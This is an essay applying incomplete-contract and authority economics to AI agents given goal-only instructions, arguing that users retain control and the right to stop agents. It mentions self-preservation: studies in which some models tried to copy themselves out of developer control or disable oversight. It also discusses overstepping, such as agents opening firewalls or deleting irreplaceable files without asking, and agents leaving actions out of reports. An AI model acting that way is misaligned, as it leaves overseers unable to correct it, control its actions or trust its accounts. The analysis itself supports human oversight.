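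The rule against double vetoes assumes that people invest in their own skills, which they take with them if they leave. Hart and Moore accept that joint ownership may be better when two people instead build something together to sell, because a sole owner could keep the whole price and the other person would have no reason to help.

### What the results require

The argument assumes that the parties are self-interested. If the people running the plant cared about the manager's profit as much as the plant's, they would maximize the combined profit and invest the efficient 100 whoever owned the mine, so ownership would not matter. The argument also assumes, as Maskin and Tirole pointed out, that the parties can forecast what they stand to gain or lose.

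Both sides must know what a deal is worth to the other, although a court need not. Suppose the mine's owner believes that low-ash coal would save the plant $3 million, when it would save only $1.5 million. The owner asks for $2 million and takes the plant's refusal for a bluff. They don't make the switch, even though it would have left them $500,000 better off in total. This mistake can't happen in the standard model, because both parties know the true figure.

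The theory assumes that the bargaining is quick, cheap and successful, and that each side can afford what it wants. Moore calls full efficiency at this stage a sensible starting point but would prefer to move away from that assumption, because bad decisions after the gap appears seem to him to matter even more in practice than poor investments before it. Schmitz, in *Moral Hazard and the Property Rights Approach*, keeps the rest of the theory but allows problems of hidden effort to arise after the investment, and finds that this may overturn the theory's central conclusions.

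Moore prefers another model by Grossman and Hart, in which nobody renegotiates. A contract sets one price if the parties trade and another if they don't, and it may give one of them the power to decide whether to trade. Suppose the price with trade is $50 higher than the price without it. A buyer with control insists on trading whenever the good is worth more than $50 to them. If it is worth $60 but costs the seller $80 to make, the trade destroys $20. A seller with control insists on trading whenever the good costs less than $50 to make, even if the buyer values it at less than it costs. If both must agree, they will sometimes miss a worthwhile trade, as when a buyer who values the good at $45 refuses to pay an extra $50 for it, even though it costs only $30 to make.

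Each arrangement leads to different mistakes, and the best arrangement depends on which mistakes are likely to do serious harm. Investments play no part in this model. It fits the case of an agent that opens a port before its user can object better than the boiler example does, because nobody pays the agent to reconsider.

Ownership must also be secure. Foss and Foss (2014), in *Coasian and modern property rights economics*, complain that the theory treats ownership as clear, indivisible and perfectly enforced. Hart and Moore, for example, rule out the possibility that the manager secretly sells the mine to a third person before the plant's boiler has been chosen. An older group of property-rights economists, who followed Ronald Coase, did not assume that ownership has these qualities. Some of them defined a property right as effective control, which is close to Aghion and Tirole's real authority.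 By that definition, even a thief has a property right in the stolen goods. Coase also thought of land as a bundle of permitted actions, which can be divided among several people. For example, a neighbour may have the right to walk across a field that its owner has no right to build on.

The results also assume that having an asset makes investment more worthwhile even without a deal, so that *r*′ rises, but never above *R*′. Moore regrets that such a simple idea about power depends on assumptions about slopes.

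The predictions also depend on the equal split. Moore reports that they can change radically under de Meza and Lockwood's version of the bargaining, in which a party's fallback counts only if that party would do better by leaving. In the boiler example, a plant without the mine would get half of *R*, or 10√*i*, and invest 25 as before. With the mine, it could get 12√*i* by leaving. The manager would only have to match that, so the plant would invest 36 instead of 64. If the fallback were only 8√*i*, the threat to leave wouldn't be credible, and owning the mine wouldn't affect the investment.

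People may also invest in the wrong things. An owner can spend money on improving their fallback purely to get a larger share, which does nothing for the joint project. *Theory of firm scope* (Hart and Holmström, 2002) cites extensions of the model in which it is sometimes best to take assets away from people to discourage this. Hart and Moore (1990) recognised a related problem, in which people would otherwise invest too much and the threat of hold-up helps by curbing the excess.

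### Holmström's criticism

Holmström (1999), in *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, objected that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. The owners in the model are people who invest and bargain. If ownership is meant to motivate them, the logic suggests giving each asset to the person it would motivate most. A delivery company's drivers might then own their vans, and its accountant the office computer. In reality, firms own nearly all the productive assets they use, and employees rarely own any.

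One reply comes from Hart and Moore's own result about assets that depend on each other. Holmström, in *Grossman-Hart (1986) as a Theory of Markets*, accepts that this result suggests one explanation for why ownership is so concentrated. The explanation works well for a boiler and the turbine it drives, but less well for a hundred delivery vans, since each van can make its rounds without the others.

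Hart had already admitted a related weakness in 1989. The theory treats ownership and control as the same thing, which may suit a partnership but not a large public company, whose shareholders leave most decisions to managers. In *A Theory of Firm Scope*, Hart and Holmström later accepted that the approach fits owner-managed firms better than large companies. They added managers who get personal satisfactions from their work that they can't transfer, and owners who can divert a firm's profit. This conceded much of the criticism, because the original model can't describe a large firm without such additions.

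Holmström compares a firm to an island with its own economy. Control of the assets lets the chief executive set the rules for everyone who does business there, including how the firm rewards them. A firm can use weaker individual incentives to get people to cooperate, which would be hard to arrange if each of them owned some of the equipment. Workers, customers and suppliers can leave, which limits how far the chief executive can abuse the position.

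Holmström also came to admire the original theory because he thinks it explains more about markets than about firms. Economists had found it easy to explain why firms merge and much harder to explain why they stay apart. Grossman and Hart showed that independent owners work hard partly because they can refuse to trade and go elsewhere.

His criticism does little to weaken the idea that control of an asset includes the decisions a contract leaves out, since his own account of the firm relies on it. It does show how little the theory explains about decisions inside a company. If the company owns an employee's laptop, and no policy or law covers public addresses, the theory gives the decision about them to the company. It doesn't identify who in the company should decide, and the security team, the employee's manager and the employee may each assume that the choice is theirs.

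## Whether the agent holds residual control

An agent that opens a firewall without asking looks somewhat like the owner of Hart's coal mine, who chose which coal to supply because the contract didn't mention ash content. The request to share an app doesn't mention public addresses, so the agent chooses the address. A goal-only instruction may therefore seem to give the agent the residual control right.

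Some requests leave almost everything open. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Kolt asks whether the agent may use any platform or whether the request has implicit limits. If leaving a decision unspecified gave the agent control over it, this user would have given up almost every decision about the $100,000.

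### Who owns the machine

In Hart's theory, residual control comes from owning the asset. Here the asset is a computer, which belongs to the user or the user's employer. A request that doesn't mention addresses therefore leaves the choice of address with the computer's owner.

Hart and Moore's narrower definition of ownership, the power to exclude others, leads to the same conclusion. The owner can end the agent's session, change its password or uninstall it. An agent with an administrator's password might also be able to lock the owner out, but that wouldn't make it the owner, just as a locksmith doesn't come to own a house by changing its locks.

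The agent couldn't own the computer even if the user wanted to give it away. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, points out that AI agents cannot hold property or form agreements. It says this may change, and mentions Wyoming's experiment with a type of company for "decentralized autonomous organizations" as a possible step towards legal personhood. Even if agents could own property, they would own only what somebody had transferred to them, and a request to share an app doesn't transfer ownership of anything.

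The agent is more like the mine's manager after the plant has bought the mine. The manager still makes dozens of decisions a day that nobody has specified, but the plant can overrule any of them. Hart's exception is the indispensable manager, who can demand a huge raise for obeying. Few users depend on one agent that much, because most can quickly switch to a competing product. The agent won't demand more pay, although the company that supplies it may raise the price.

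A better version of the claim that the agent holds residual control doesn't depend on ownership. Aghion and Tirole note that formal authority can also come from a contract that gives someone the right to decide specified matters. In their model, a boss can delegate a decision completely, so that the subordinate chooses and the boss cannot intervene. But "Make this app accessible to my collaborators" would delegate the method in this sense only if the user also gave up the right to interrupt. A user who sees the agent opening the firewall and types "stop" expects it to stop, and doesn't think of the interruption as breaking a promise. The request gives the agent a permission that the user can withdraw. How far that permission extends is a separate question, which the law of agency addresses with rules about implied authority.

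### What the agent has to protect

The present owner may not be the best one, because under Grossman and Hart's theory ownership should go to whoever has the investments that most need protecting. If agents had important investments at stake, users might benefit from transferring some control to them.

An agent makes something like an investment. Before it shares the app, it may read forty files, work out how the app uses its database and test three ways of serving the page. Most of this work would be useless on any other machine. But the user or the employer pays for the computing, and the agent receives no profit that the user could take from it in later bargaining. Ownership would not improve the agent's fallback either, although it improves the plant's in Moore's formula. The agent gets nothing if the talks fail, whoever owns the laptop, and it would read the same forty files either way.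 It is also easy to replace, and Hart and Moore found that people who are easily replaced and have nothing to invest should have no control.

The user, on the other hand, may have years of photographs, settings and half-finished work on the machine. If agents could overrule their users, a sensible user would keep important files on another computer and put up with the nuisance of moving them back and forth, like the plant that builds halfway between several mines.

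Control can also serve as a perk. Aghion and Tirole observe that letting employees choose their own clothes and hairstyle may do little for their work but matters a great deal to them, so an employer who leaves the choice to them can pay lower wages. In the model, the boss keeps a decision when the ratio

*B*(1 − α) / *b*(1 − β)

is high enough. Here *B* is what the boss gains from the boss's favourite option and *b* is what the subordinate gains from the subordinate's favourite. If the other side chooses instead, the boss still gets a fraction α of *B* and the subordinate a fraction β of *b*. As *b* approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit, so the boss should keep every decision that matters to the boss at all. An agent accepts the job on any terms and needs no perk.

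*Agents Aren't Agents* is too confident in stating that AI models have no self-preserving motives, a claim that would put *b* at zero. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which some models, given the opportunity, tried to copy themselves out of their developer's control or to disable oversight that interfered with a goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect some conflict even in ordinary systems, whenever the reward a system pursues differs from what people want.

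Having a motive is still different from having an investment. In the theory, the mine manager's ideas deserve protection because they make the mine more valuable, and both sides can share the gain. An agent's determination to finish a task by any route creates no gain to share, and protecting it would only make bad plans harder to stop.

Hart does describe a branch of the theory in which control protects enjoyment. In a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, an investor funds a firm whose manager gets personal satisfaction from running it. The manager can't transfer this satisfaction to the investor and is too poor to pay the investor to respect it. Under some assumptions, the manager should have control when the satisfaction is large relative to the profit at stake, and the investor should otherwise. This argument would support giving an AI agent control only if the agent had satisfactions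 that ought to count, and whether it does is a question for the ethics of AI systems more than for the economics of contracts.

### "Selling the firm to the agent"

Economists sometimes recommend giving everything to the agent, meaning a person who works on someone else's behalf. Suppose only the manager knows what each way of running a project would cost. The owner can sell the project to the manager for a fixed sum. The manager then keeps every dollar the project earns and so has every reason to run it well. This works if the manager can afford the price and doesn't mind the risk.

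Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the idea to AI by treating property rights as a way of determining a reward function, although at first sight they seem to favour giving AI systems property rights. For them, selling the firm to an AI system means giving it the true human objective in place of a narrow score for one task. Their example is a system that tags photographs on a social network. Its developers might also reward it for the size of the network, for advertising revenue or for avoiding bad publicity. When Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas, the mistake probably hurt the company on all of these measures, so a system rewarded on them would have had an incentive to avoid it.

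A person who buys a firm gets the right to run it and also its profits, which change the buyer's motives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's version of this sale transfers only the motives. An agent that shared all its user's aims would probably choose a better address for the app, but on a company laptop the security team could still forbid that choice.

If developers could train an agent to want exactly what its user wants, the right to decide would matter less. The two would choose the same plan whenever they knew the same facts. The right matters because training falls short of this and because the user and the agent usually know different things.

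### Choosing the task later

An older theory, Simon's (1951) *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, deals directly with work whose details are decided later. It distinguishes a sales contract from an employment contract. In a sale, the parties agree in advance on exactly what the seller will do. In employment, they agree on a wage, and the worker lets the boss choose the task later from a limited range, which Simon called the worker's "area of acceptance".

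The boss gains by waiting to choose the task. Suppose that each day typing is equally likely to be worth $120 or $60 to the boss, and the same is true of filing, independently of typing. A contract for typing alone is worth $90 a day on average. A boss who can choose each morning gets $120 unless both tasks are worth $60, which happens a quarter of the time, so the choice is worth $105 a day on average. The advantage grows as the boss's needs become harder to predict.

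The range has limits because the worker may dislike some tasks. The boss will switch the worker to filing on the one day in four when filing is worth $60 more than typing. If the worker would pay $20 to avoid a day's filing, an extra $5 a day in wages covers it, and both sides can still gain. If the worker would pay $80, every switch leaves the two of them $20 worse off in total, but the boss would still order it because the wage is already fixed. 鵜野 (2020), in *雇用契約は売買契約とどう違うのか*, a Japanese review of Simon's paper, explains that the contract cannot force the boss to take the worker's feelings into account. The parties therefore do better to leave filing out of the range. A boss who expects to renew the contract may behave better, since workers accept lower wages from someone they trust.

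In Simon's account, the boss chooses from the tasks the worker would accept. A goal-only instruction reverses these roles, because the agent doing the work chooses from the methods its user would accept. The choice is left until later for much the same reason. When the user types the request, nobody knows which method will suit the machine, and the agent will be the first to find out.

Chaserant (2010), in *L'autorité ne fait pas le contrat de travail*, interprets Simon's employment contract as an ordinary purchase of labour combined with a call option, which is a right to take something later on terms fixed now. The employer holds the option. Under a goal-only instruction the agent appears to hold it, but only until the user names a method. Chaserant criticises Simon's model for missing the employee's subordination to the employer, which is how continental European lawyers define employment.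 An AI agent may hold the option and still be subordinate, because it chooses the method but has to stop when the user tells it to.

Simon also allowed for terms that the worker controls. As 鵜野 explains, the parties should write a term into the contract when their interests in it conflict sharply and there is little uncertainty about it. Otherwise, the choice should go to whichever side a wrong choice would affect more. For an AI agent, this rule gives the choice to the user, who suffers if strangers reach the app, while the agent loses nothing. At most, the two sides tie on a detail like a port number, which matters to neither. The case for letting the agent choose must therefore rest on its better information and the value of the user's time.

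Choosing from a range is different from holding residual control. Hart recalls that he and Grossman first tried to explain firms through the employer's authority over tasks. They then wondered how this differed from a supply contract that lets a buyer choose how many widgets to take at agreed prices. Such a buyer has authority over the quantity but owns no part of the factory. Similarly, when a user tells an agent to pick any free port, that permission gives the agent authority only over which free port to use.

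### How often the agent decides

Aghion and Tirole's model shows how much control an agent can have without holding any right to it. Here the user is the boss, who learns which plans are good with probability *E*, while the agent learns this with probability *e*. An informed user picks the plan they like best. If neither is informed, no plan is carried out. If only the agent is informed, the user approves whatever it proposes, so the agent has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

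Suppose the user only glances at the task, so that *E* = 0.1, and the agent studies the machine thoroughly, so that *e* = 0.9. The agent then decides with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even though the user keeps every formal right. The user decides with probability 0.1, and with probability 0.09 nobody has a plan.

Whether this is bad for the user depends on how far the user's and the agent's preferences differ. Suppose that, to the user, the user's favourite plan is worth 100 and the agent's favourite is worth 80 on average. The user's expected value is then 0.10 × 100 + 0.81 × 80 = 74.8, compared with 91 if the two always agreed. The agent makes four-fifths of the decisions, but the disagreement lowers the user's expected value by only about a sixth.

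The user's formal authority can also be useful when the user knows little. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that an uninformed boss may refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has shown that the proposal avoids a harmful outcome. This works only if the boss can easily verify the evidence, so an agent would have to provide something like a list of the ports its plan would open, not just an assurance that the plan is safe.

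### Whether checking discourages the agent

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss can be better off knowing less. Research is costly to the subordinate and pays off mainly when the boss doesn't overrule the result. The subordinate therefore does research up to the point where

(1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*).

The left side is the subordinate's benefit from getting their own way, multiplied by the chance that the boss is uninformed. The right side is the cost of slightly more research. When the boss checks more, *E* rises and the subordinate does less research.

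For example, if the cost of research is *be*²/2, the subordinate chooses *e* = 1 − *E*. The table uses the same values of 100 and 80 and leaves out the cost of checking.

| | *E* | *e* | Chance that the subordinate decides | Value to the boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light checking | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 74.8 |
| More checking, and the subordinate does less research | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 70 |
| More checking, and research stays the same | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 86 |

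With a human subordinate who responds in this way, the boss loses by checking more, even if checking is free.

The last row probably describes an AI agent better. How thoroughly an agent investigates a machine depends on its training, its instructions and its computing budget. The model's result requires a subordinate who dislikes the effort of research and enjoys getting their own way, and there is no general reason to expect both in a trained system. So the result doesn't carry over automatically, and a user who checks more may lose only their own time, though reaching *E* = 0.5 could take a lot of it. Kolt warns that monitoring might not work well for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed.

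Training could bring the effect back. If developers reward an agent for using few resources, and people often replace its plans during training, its research will often be wasted, and it may learn to skip research when it expects a correction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that an agent's beliefs about what the human knows could matter in advanced systems that act strategically. Researchers could test for the effect in current agents by giving one agent the same tasks with and without telling it that an expert will review the plan, and comparing how many files it reads.

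The difference between people and agents also affects how many of each one person should supervise. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm should overload its bosses somewhat, because subordinates show more initiative when their boss has too many people to interfere much with any of them. A user with ten agents also loses control, but gains no extra initiative if the agents would have worked just as hard under supervision.

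Subordinates in the model may also keep quiet, because they will help the boss become informed only if β is greater than *e*. With *e* at 0.9, a subordinate will share information only if the boss's favourite plan would give them more than 90% of the benefit of their own. An AI agent may have no such motive, but the problem matters more for its user than for the boss, because much of what the user knows about the task comes from the agent's report. If the agent leaves the firewall out of its report, *E* is low whether it was hiding something or merely being brief.

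### Acts that nobody can undo

So far the user has had a chance to approve the plan. Aghion and Tirole also consider what they call contingent delegation, in which a subordinate goes ahead without approval and the boss may step in afterwards at a cost *c*. The boss reverses a decision only if the damage from leaving it alone is greater than *c*.

Suppose that, compared with the choice the user would have made, the agent's choice loses the user 10 minutes nine times out of ten and 200 minutes one time in ten. Undoing the agent's choice takes 30 minutes. The user will accept the small mistakes and undo the large ones, losing 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12 minutes on average. If approving the plan in advance would prevent every mistake but take 15 minutes, the user should let the agent go ahead.

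Now suppose the agent chooses to delete the only copy of a folder. The user can't undo the large mistakes either, and the average loss rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29 minutes. Approval in advance is now better, although the agent is no more likely to make a mistake than before.

In Aghion and Tirole's version, the cost of reversal lies between the small loss and the large one, so the boss sometimes uses the right to overrule. If reversal is impossible, the boss keeps the right on paper but never uses it, and the result is the same as if the boss had given the decision away for good. A right to overrule an irreversible act is therefore useful to the user only before the agent acts, and only if the user knows the act is coming.

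A landlord can charge a tenant who paints without permission for the damage, but a user has no such claim against an agent, which has no assets. The agent's provider does have assets, but *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that providers often cap their liability in their terms of service.

### Giving agents some of the rights

Miehling and colleagues propose dividing residual control between agents and people. Agents would keep local, very urgent decisions, such as a vehicle's evasive manoeuvres, and decisions that depend on information available only through their direct interaction with the environment. They would also handle heavy computation and routine choices with clear measures of success and limited risk. People would keep long-term strategy, new tasks that call for value judgements, and decisions with significant or irreversible safety risks. An agent that was unsure could pass a decision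 to a person.

Their case is strongest when there is no time to ask. If an agent sees an intruder copying files from the user's computer, it should probably cut the network connection at once. Irreversibility is no reason to wait here, because the user can restore the connection later but can't get the files back from the intruder.

In other cases the categories conflict. Suppose an agent is looking after a server overnight and the disk is almost full. Deleting some old records would keep the server running. The agent should make this decision because it is urgent and local and only the agent can see the disk, but the deletion is irreversible, which may be a reason to leave it to a person. Miehling and colleagues don't say which consideration comes first. Irreversibility should usually take priority, because the user can correct most other mistakes in the morning. The agent could also look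 for a reversible option, such as moving the records to another disk.

The category for information that only the agent has is too broad for work on a user's computer. The agent sees almost everything on the machine before the user does, including whether the firewall is open, so the category could cover nearly every decision in the task.

Miehling and colleagues worry that many low-risk decisions could add up to a serious risk. If each of a hundred decisions has an independent 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent could therefore stay within its limits on every decision and still be likely to cause harm over a long task.

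A user could adopt the whole scheme without giving the agent residual control in Grossman and Hart's sense. The agent would have a list of specific rights, and the machine's owner would keep every other decision and could shorten the list. A user can therefore take back the choice of ports by typing a sentence, without paying for it, whereas the mine's owner could demand $2 million a year to give up the choice of coal.

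On these arguments, a goal-only instruction gives an agent permission to choose, and often most of the real authority, but no residual control right. Aghion and Tirole describe a boss who builds a reputation for overruling subordinates only in important matters. This boss leaves small decisions to them but keeps the right to make those decisions. A user who lets an agent choose port numbers and restart programs does much the same, and can take back either decision until the agent acts.

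## How a user's unstated preferences differ from a contracting party's

An agent with permission to choose an app's address still has to work out which address its user would want. Firms that sign a contract with gaps can protect themselves in several ways that are unavailable to a user who types a seven-word instruction and steps away.

### Nobody prices the gap

Firms that leave a gap in a contract can adjust the price to allow for it. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) illustrates the standard theory with a buyer who will need a widget worth $100 that costs the seller nothing to make. The two sides don't fix a price in advance, and they expect to split the $100 equally later. If many sellers compete for the buyer at the start, one will pay $50 up front for the chance to earn $50 later, so the buyer ends up with the whole $100.

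A user who leaves the firewall out of a request may never have thought about firewalls, and gets no discount for the omission. This makes it harder to argue that the user accepted the risk in return for something. The same argument works fairly well between firms that sign an incomplete contract. The coal mine's owner, for example, can say that the plant knew the contract didn't mention ash and paid a price that reflected this.

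### Whose interests count

A contract has to serve both sides. If a coal contract between a mine and a power plant doesn't mention ash, a sensible way to fill the gap is to weigh what low-ash coal would save the plant against what it would cost the mine. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that human agents bring their own interests to a job, whereas an AI agent should in principle share the goal of the person who sets it. The agent then has only the user's interests to weigh. If an expiring link takes the agent forty steps and a permanent one takes four, the difference matters only if the user has to pay for the extra steps or wait for them.

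Much of the theory then doesn't apply, because there is no gain to divide and no reason to compromise. But other people's claims still limit what the agent may do. If the app's folder contains customers' phone numbers, the agent shouldn't publish them, even if the user wouldn't mind. These claims work like the laws and customs in Hart's definition of ownership, which restrict the owner regardless of what the owner wants. The company that supplies the agent also has interests, such as selling web hosting. Those shouldn't influence the choice of address, although a user would find it hard to tell if they did.

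### What each side can see

The parties in Hart's models can see the gap in their contract and know what each outcome is worth to the other. An agent may be unable to observe how much its user would mind if strangers opened the app, so the difficulty arises before anyone needs to prove anything to a court.

The user also lacks information. Whether a permanent address is a good idea depends partly on how often strangers probe the machine, which the agent can find out, and partly on how much harm a leak would do, which the user knows better. Economists can build models in which each side has private information, but Hart and Moore remarked in 2008 that this approach had not been very fruitful in the theory of the firm.

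### Finding out too late

The plant and the mine can renegotiate before anyone digs the coal, but a user may not learn that there was a choice about the address until they read the agent's final summary or a stranger's email. By then the agent has already acted, so any discussion is about how to fix the result.

### Who pays for a mistake

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that a human mover who breaks a vase may have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. An agent that deletes a folder has no money to pay with and no career to lose. Its developers can penalise such mistakes in training, which may make it more careful but doesn't compensate the user.

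Damages also let a contractor ignore some of the client's preferences. Suppose a shortcut saves an hour but has a 1% chance of destroying work worth $5,000, for an expected loss of $50. A contractor who must pay for any damage in full can compare the $50 with the value of their own hour, and the client is compensated if the work is destroyed. When an AI agent takes the shortcut, the user gains the hour and bears any loss. The right choice then depends on what the user's hour is worth and how much the user dislikes risk, so the agent needs to know more about the user than the contractor needs to know about the client.

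### Contracts as reference points

In their 2008 paper, Hart and Moore distinguish "perfunctory" performance, which keeps to the letter of a contract, from "consummate" performance, which keeps to its spirit. A judge can tell whether a caterer served food at a wedding but not whether the cake was any good. In the model, a caterer who feels fairly treated is willing to bake a good cake, but one who feels short-changed skimps on the ingredients, which Hart and Moore call "shading".

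The contract determines what counts as fair treatment. Each side feels entitled to the best outcome the contract permits, and its grievance is the difference between that outcome and the actual one. In Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart's model, a party with a grievance of *a* dollars shades until the other side has lost θ*a*, where θ is a fraction.

Suppose the buyer and seller of the $100 widget leave the price open and later settle on $60. The buyer, who felt entitled to pay nothing, has a grievance of $60, and the seller, who felt entitled to the full $100, has a grievance of $40. If θ is 0.5, shading costs them $50 in total, and any other price would have led to the same loss. If they had fixed the price at the start, while sellers were still competing, neither would have had anything to resent later.

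Fixing everything in advance has a drawback too. Hart and Moore imagine a host who hires a musician for an evening without knowing whether Bach or Shostakovich will suit the guests. Suppose the right composer is worth $30 more to the host but costs the musician $10 more in effort. If the host chooses on the night, the musician has a grievance of $10 and shades by $5. If the contract names Bach, that is the wrong composer half the time, and each mistake wastes $20, for an average loss of $10. The host should therefore choose. Hart and Moore interpret this arrangement as employment. If the choice mattered more to the musician, it might be better to let the musician decide, as with an independent contractor.

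Hart, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in an experimental paper also called *Contracts as Reference Points*, found significant shading under flexible contracts and much less under rigid ones. In Hart's simplified account, students playing buyers could offer either a fixed price of about 10 or a range up to 16, which allowed trade even when the seller's costs were high. After trading, sellers could shade by paying a small amount to inflict a large loss on the buyer. Buyers earned more with the fixed price because sellers rarely punished them under it. If sellers had been fully rational, they would never have punished buyers, and the range should have been the better offer.

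### When only the user can feel aggrieved

An agent that has changed a web page's typeface ten times has no obvious reason to do the eleventh change badly out of resentment. If its effort doesn't depend on how fairly the user treats it, half of Hart and Moore's model no longer applies. An AI musician would play whatever the host chose, and the $5 of shading would not occur. The model's argument for settling details in advance no longer applies either, because it relied on late choices causing bad feeling in the other party. A user can leave the typeface open and choose it later, losing only the time it takes.

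The user can still be disappointed, but has nobody to pass the disappointment on to. Hart and Moore's buyers retaliate by paying late or withholding useful information. A user who withholds information from an agent mostly gets worse work, and cancelling the subscription hurts the company that supplies the agent. Hart and Moore briefly consider a buyer who has to "eat" the grievance instead of shifting it to the seller, and they expect similar results. In that case, if the best outcome allowed by a request is worth 100 to the user and the agent's choice is worth 70, the grievance is 30. With θ at 0.5, the user loses half of that and ends up with 70 − 15 = 55.

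This loss occurs only when the agent picks something other than the user's favourite. The half of the model that still applies therefore supports loose instructions if the user makes the final choice, but implies a greater loss from them if the agent does.

The wording of a request may not determine what the user feels entitled to. Hart suggests that sellers in the experiment accepted a low fixed price because competition had set it, but competition doesn't set the wording of a user's request. A user whose agent deleted family photographs to make room for an app would not accept the excuse that the request hadn't ruled it out. However, Hart cites some evidence that people regard a contract's terms as fair even without competition, so the wording may have some influence. For example, a user who asks for a quick draft will probably accept a rough one.

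People also compare what they get with things outside the contract. Hart and Moore give the example of an employee who is content with a wage until the firm pays more to a new hire who is no better. Similarly, a user may be happy with an expiring link until a colleague's agent sets up a permanent one.

### Preferences the user has not formed

In these comparisons, the user has a preference but hasn't stated it. A user who doesn't know the options may not have formed a preference yet, and then even an agent that guesses well has no preference to infer.

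*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) sorts the features of a product by what a person needs before forming a preference. People can usually name a price limit when asked, but they may need to see examples before choosing a style, and they may need an explanation before choosing between viscose and lyocell. On a computer, a user can probably name the app when asked, but needs to see a few layouts to pick one and needs an explanation to pick a firewall rule.

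The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they were pretending to buy. For each feature, people could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Most people know more about sweaters than about firewalls, so users would probably need more help with network settings.

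Open questions don't work well for finding unstated preferences. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of how agents work with users, describes a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates and realises they want one only when the agent mentions a shoe that has it. Asking the runner for any other requirements would not have revealed this preference.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with simulated users, who could express only the wishes they had already discovered. When the researchers prompted a Llama model to help these users discover what they wanted, it mainly asked questions they couldn't answer, and its discovery score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. A Qwen model with the same prompt offered concrete options instead, and its discovery score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%.

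A user who doesn't know the options can't make good rules about them. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, model a principal, the person delegating a decision, who is unaware of some available actions. If she lists only forbidden actions, the agent may do something harmful that she never imagined, but a list of only permitted actions can't include a good option she has never heard of.

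### Informed choice, past behaviour and common practice

Suppose a user has always shared work by emailing files, while most people in the same office use permanent public addresses. After a two-minute explanation, this user would choose a link that expires on Friday. "What the user would want" could then mean email (based on past behaviour), a public address (based on common practice) or the expiring link (based on informed choice).

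Informed choice has the best claim because it applies the user's own aims to the options that really exist, but the result can depend on who informs the user. Kim and colleagues assume in their model that an assistant can only bring out wishes a user is already disposed to have. They acknowledge that real users may start with no direction, which gives the assistant more influence over what those users come to want.

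Auster and Pavoni show how an expert could abuse this influence. Suppose a company would let its purchasing manager spend up to $1,000 on a printer if it knew every model on the market. The manager prefers expensive printers and doesn't mention any that cost between $800 and $1,300. The company wants the manager to be able to buy something better than an $800 printer when the job requires it, so it may raise the limit to $1,300. In a survey of about 1,400 Italian investors, they found that advisers offered less knowledgeable customers fewer products, and that these customers saw the products as more extreme. An AI agent could cause the same harm without the manager's motive. If it offers only email and a permanent address to be brief, the user may pick the address without learning about the expiring link.

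Auster and Pavoni also find conditions under which the principal gains by letting the agent propose new options after it has learned more about the task. An AI agent that inspects the machine before suggesting an expiring link does something similar. In their model, though, the agent then has less reason to reveal all the options at the start.

An agent can infer preferences from past behaviour without taking up the user's time. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that explicit preference statements are often highly informative but scarce, so developers frequently rely on preferences inferred from behaviour. This works when the user knew the alternatives. If a user had never heard of expiring links, years of emailing files show very little about whether they would prefer them. The record may also contain the agent's own decisions. If the agent opened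 a public address last month and the user didn't notice, the lack of complaint doesn't show that the user likes public addresses.

Common practice is useful for a new user because the agent can follow it without any history of that user's choices, and the result will at least seem normal to other people. But it can be wrong for a particular user, and sometimes for most users, since plenty of people share files carelessly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out how much the right choice varies even in the vase example. If the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, nobody will care about the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred to the patients.

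Past behaviour and common practice are therefore best treated as evidence of what an informed user would choose. Past behaviour is the better evidence if the user knew the options; otherwise, common practice is. Sometimes even an informed user has no preference. When shoppers in Saracay and colleagues' study asked for an explanation, they still stated no preference after receiving it in a quarter of cases.

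### Instructions as evidence

An agent can also treat the instruction as evidence of what the user wants. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, imagine a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice. The owner wants each customer to pay once, but didn't know that the request put this at risk.

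To find out how common such gaps are, the researchers sampled 100 real coding sessions, averaging 17.11 user turns, from a collection called SWE-chat. Human annotators judged that 56% of the first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. In those sessions, they judged that an agent could have inferred in advance 52.49% of the useful requirements that users added later. This count excluded replies like "yes" and "continue".

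According to the paper's abstract, the agent could have inferred these requirements from the project. But the annotators also counted evidence that appeared during the session, such as error messages and the results of earlier work, so the figure doesn't mean that an agent could have worked out half of the missing requirements before it started. The annotators also knew what the user went on to ask for, which makes a requirement look easier to predict. The description of the study doesn't report how often the annotators agreed.

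Liu and colleagues also built a test of 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each task has five requirements, and the first instruction covers at most two of them. The agent can discover the rest from the code, the records or its own experiments. It can question a simulated user, but that user doesn't know the missing requirements either. The agent gets up to four attempts, and after a failed one the user reports a consequence, such as a customer being charged twice.

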